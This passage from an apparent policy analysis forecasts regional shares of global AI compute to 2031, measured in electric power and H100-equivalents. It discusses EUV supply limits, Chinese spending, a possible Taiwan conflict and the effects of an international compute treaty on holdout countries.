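If the two governments waited until 2031 to sign, the treaty would cover a similar percentage but leave out about eleven times as much capacity, measured in electric power. The increase in computing power would be even larger, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

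China's forecast share of 15 percent is also measured by electric power. Its present share is 11.5 percent by that measure but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. If that ratio held, 15 percent by power would be roughly 7 percent in H100-equivalents. The forecast would then be compatible with Epoch AI's expectation that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia.

The regional figures don't all measure the same thing, since the Chinese share counts compute by who owns it and the European share by where it is located. The American share is what remains after subtracting the others, so any errors in them carry over to it.

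### What would prove the forecasts wrong

Total growth is the easiest assumption to test. Europe 2031 forecasts that yearly growth in power will slow from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines. Some slowdown looks unavoidable, because growth of 2.2-fold a year would bring the world to about 1,500 gigawatts by the start of 2031, and all the EUV machines expected by then could produce chips for at most 870, even if they made only AI chips. But the slowdown could come later than Europe 2031 forecasts. If the world passed 370 gigawatts in 2029, as it would on the present trend, it would be about two years ahead of the forecast.

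Countries outside the United States, China and Europe would need about 41 gigawatts to hold 11 percent of 370 gigawatts. Europe 2031 lists almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects, including the Gulf campuses, so existing and smaller sites would have to supply the other 17. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the building time for a gigawatt site at about two years, so the 11 percent estimate is too high unless most of the announced projects are under construction by 2029.

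China's share depends more on politics and engineering. Large American exports, or Chinese EUV machines before 2030, would probably push it above the forecast. A surge in Chinese spending could too. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones and get about twice as much compute for their money. These estimates imply that American companies add eight to ten times as much compute. The spending gap is the larger of the two, and the Chinese government could narrow it fairly quickly if it decided to spend more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also treats the outcome as a matter of policy and describes two scenarios for competition between the countries, though Anthropic is an American developer arguing for its own country to stay ahead.

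A war over Taiwan would change every row of the table, because it could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips at once. The existing shares would then stay fixed, much as they would under a treaty that halted production, but nobody would be inspecting the chips.

The forecasts also assume no treaty. If one began in 2031 and cut off the holdouts, the parties' stock would grow more slowly, so the holdouts' share would also shrink more slowly. If the parties' stock grew only 1.25-fold in a year, the holdouts' share would fall from 18 percent to 15 percent, rather than to 8 percent.
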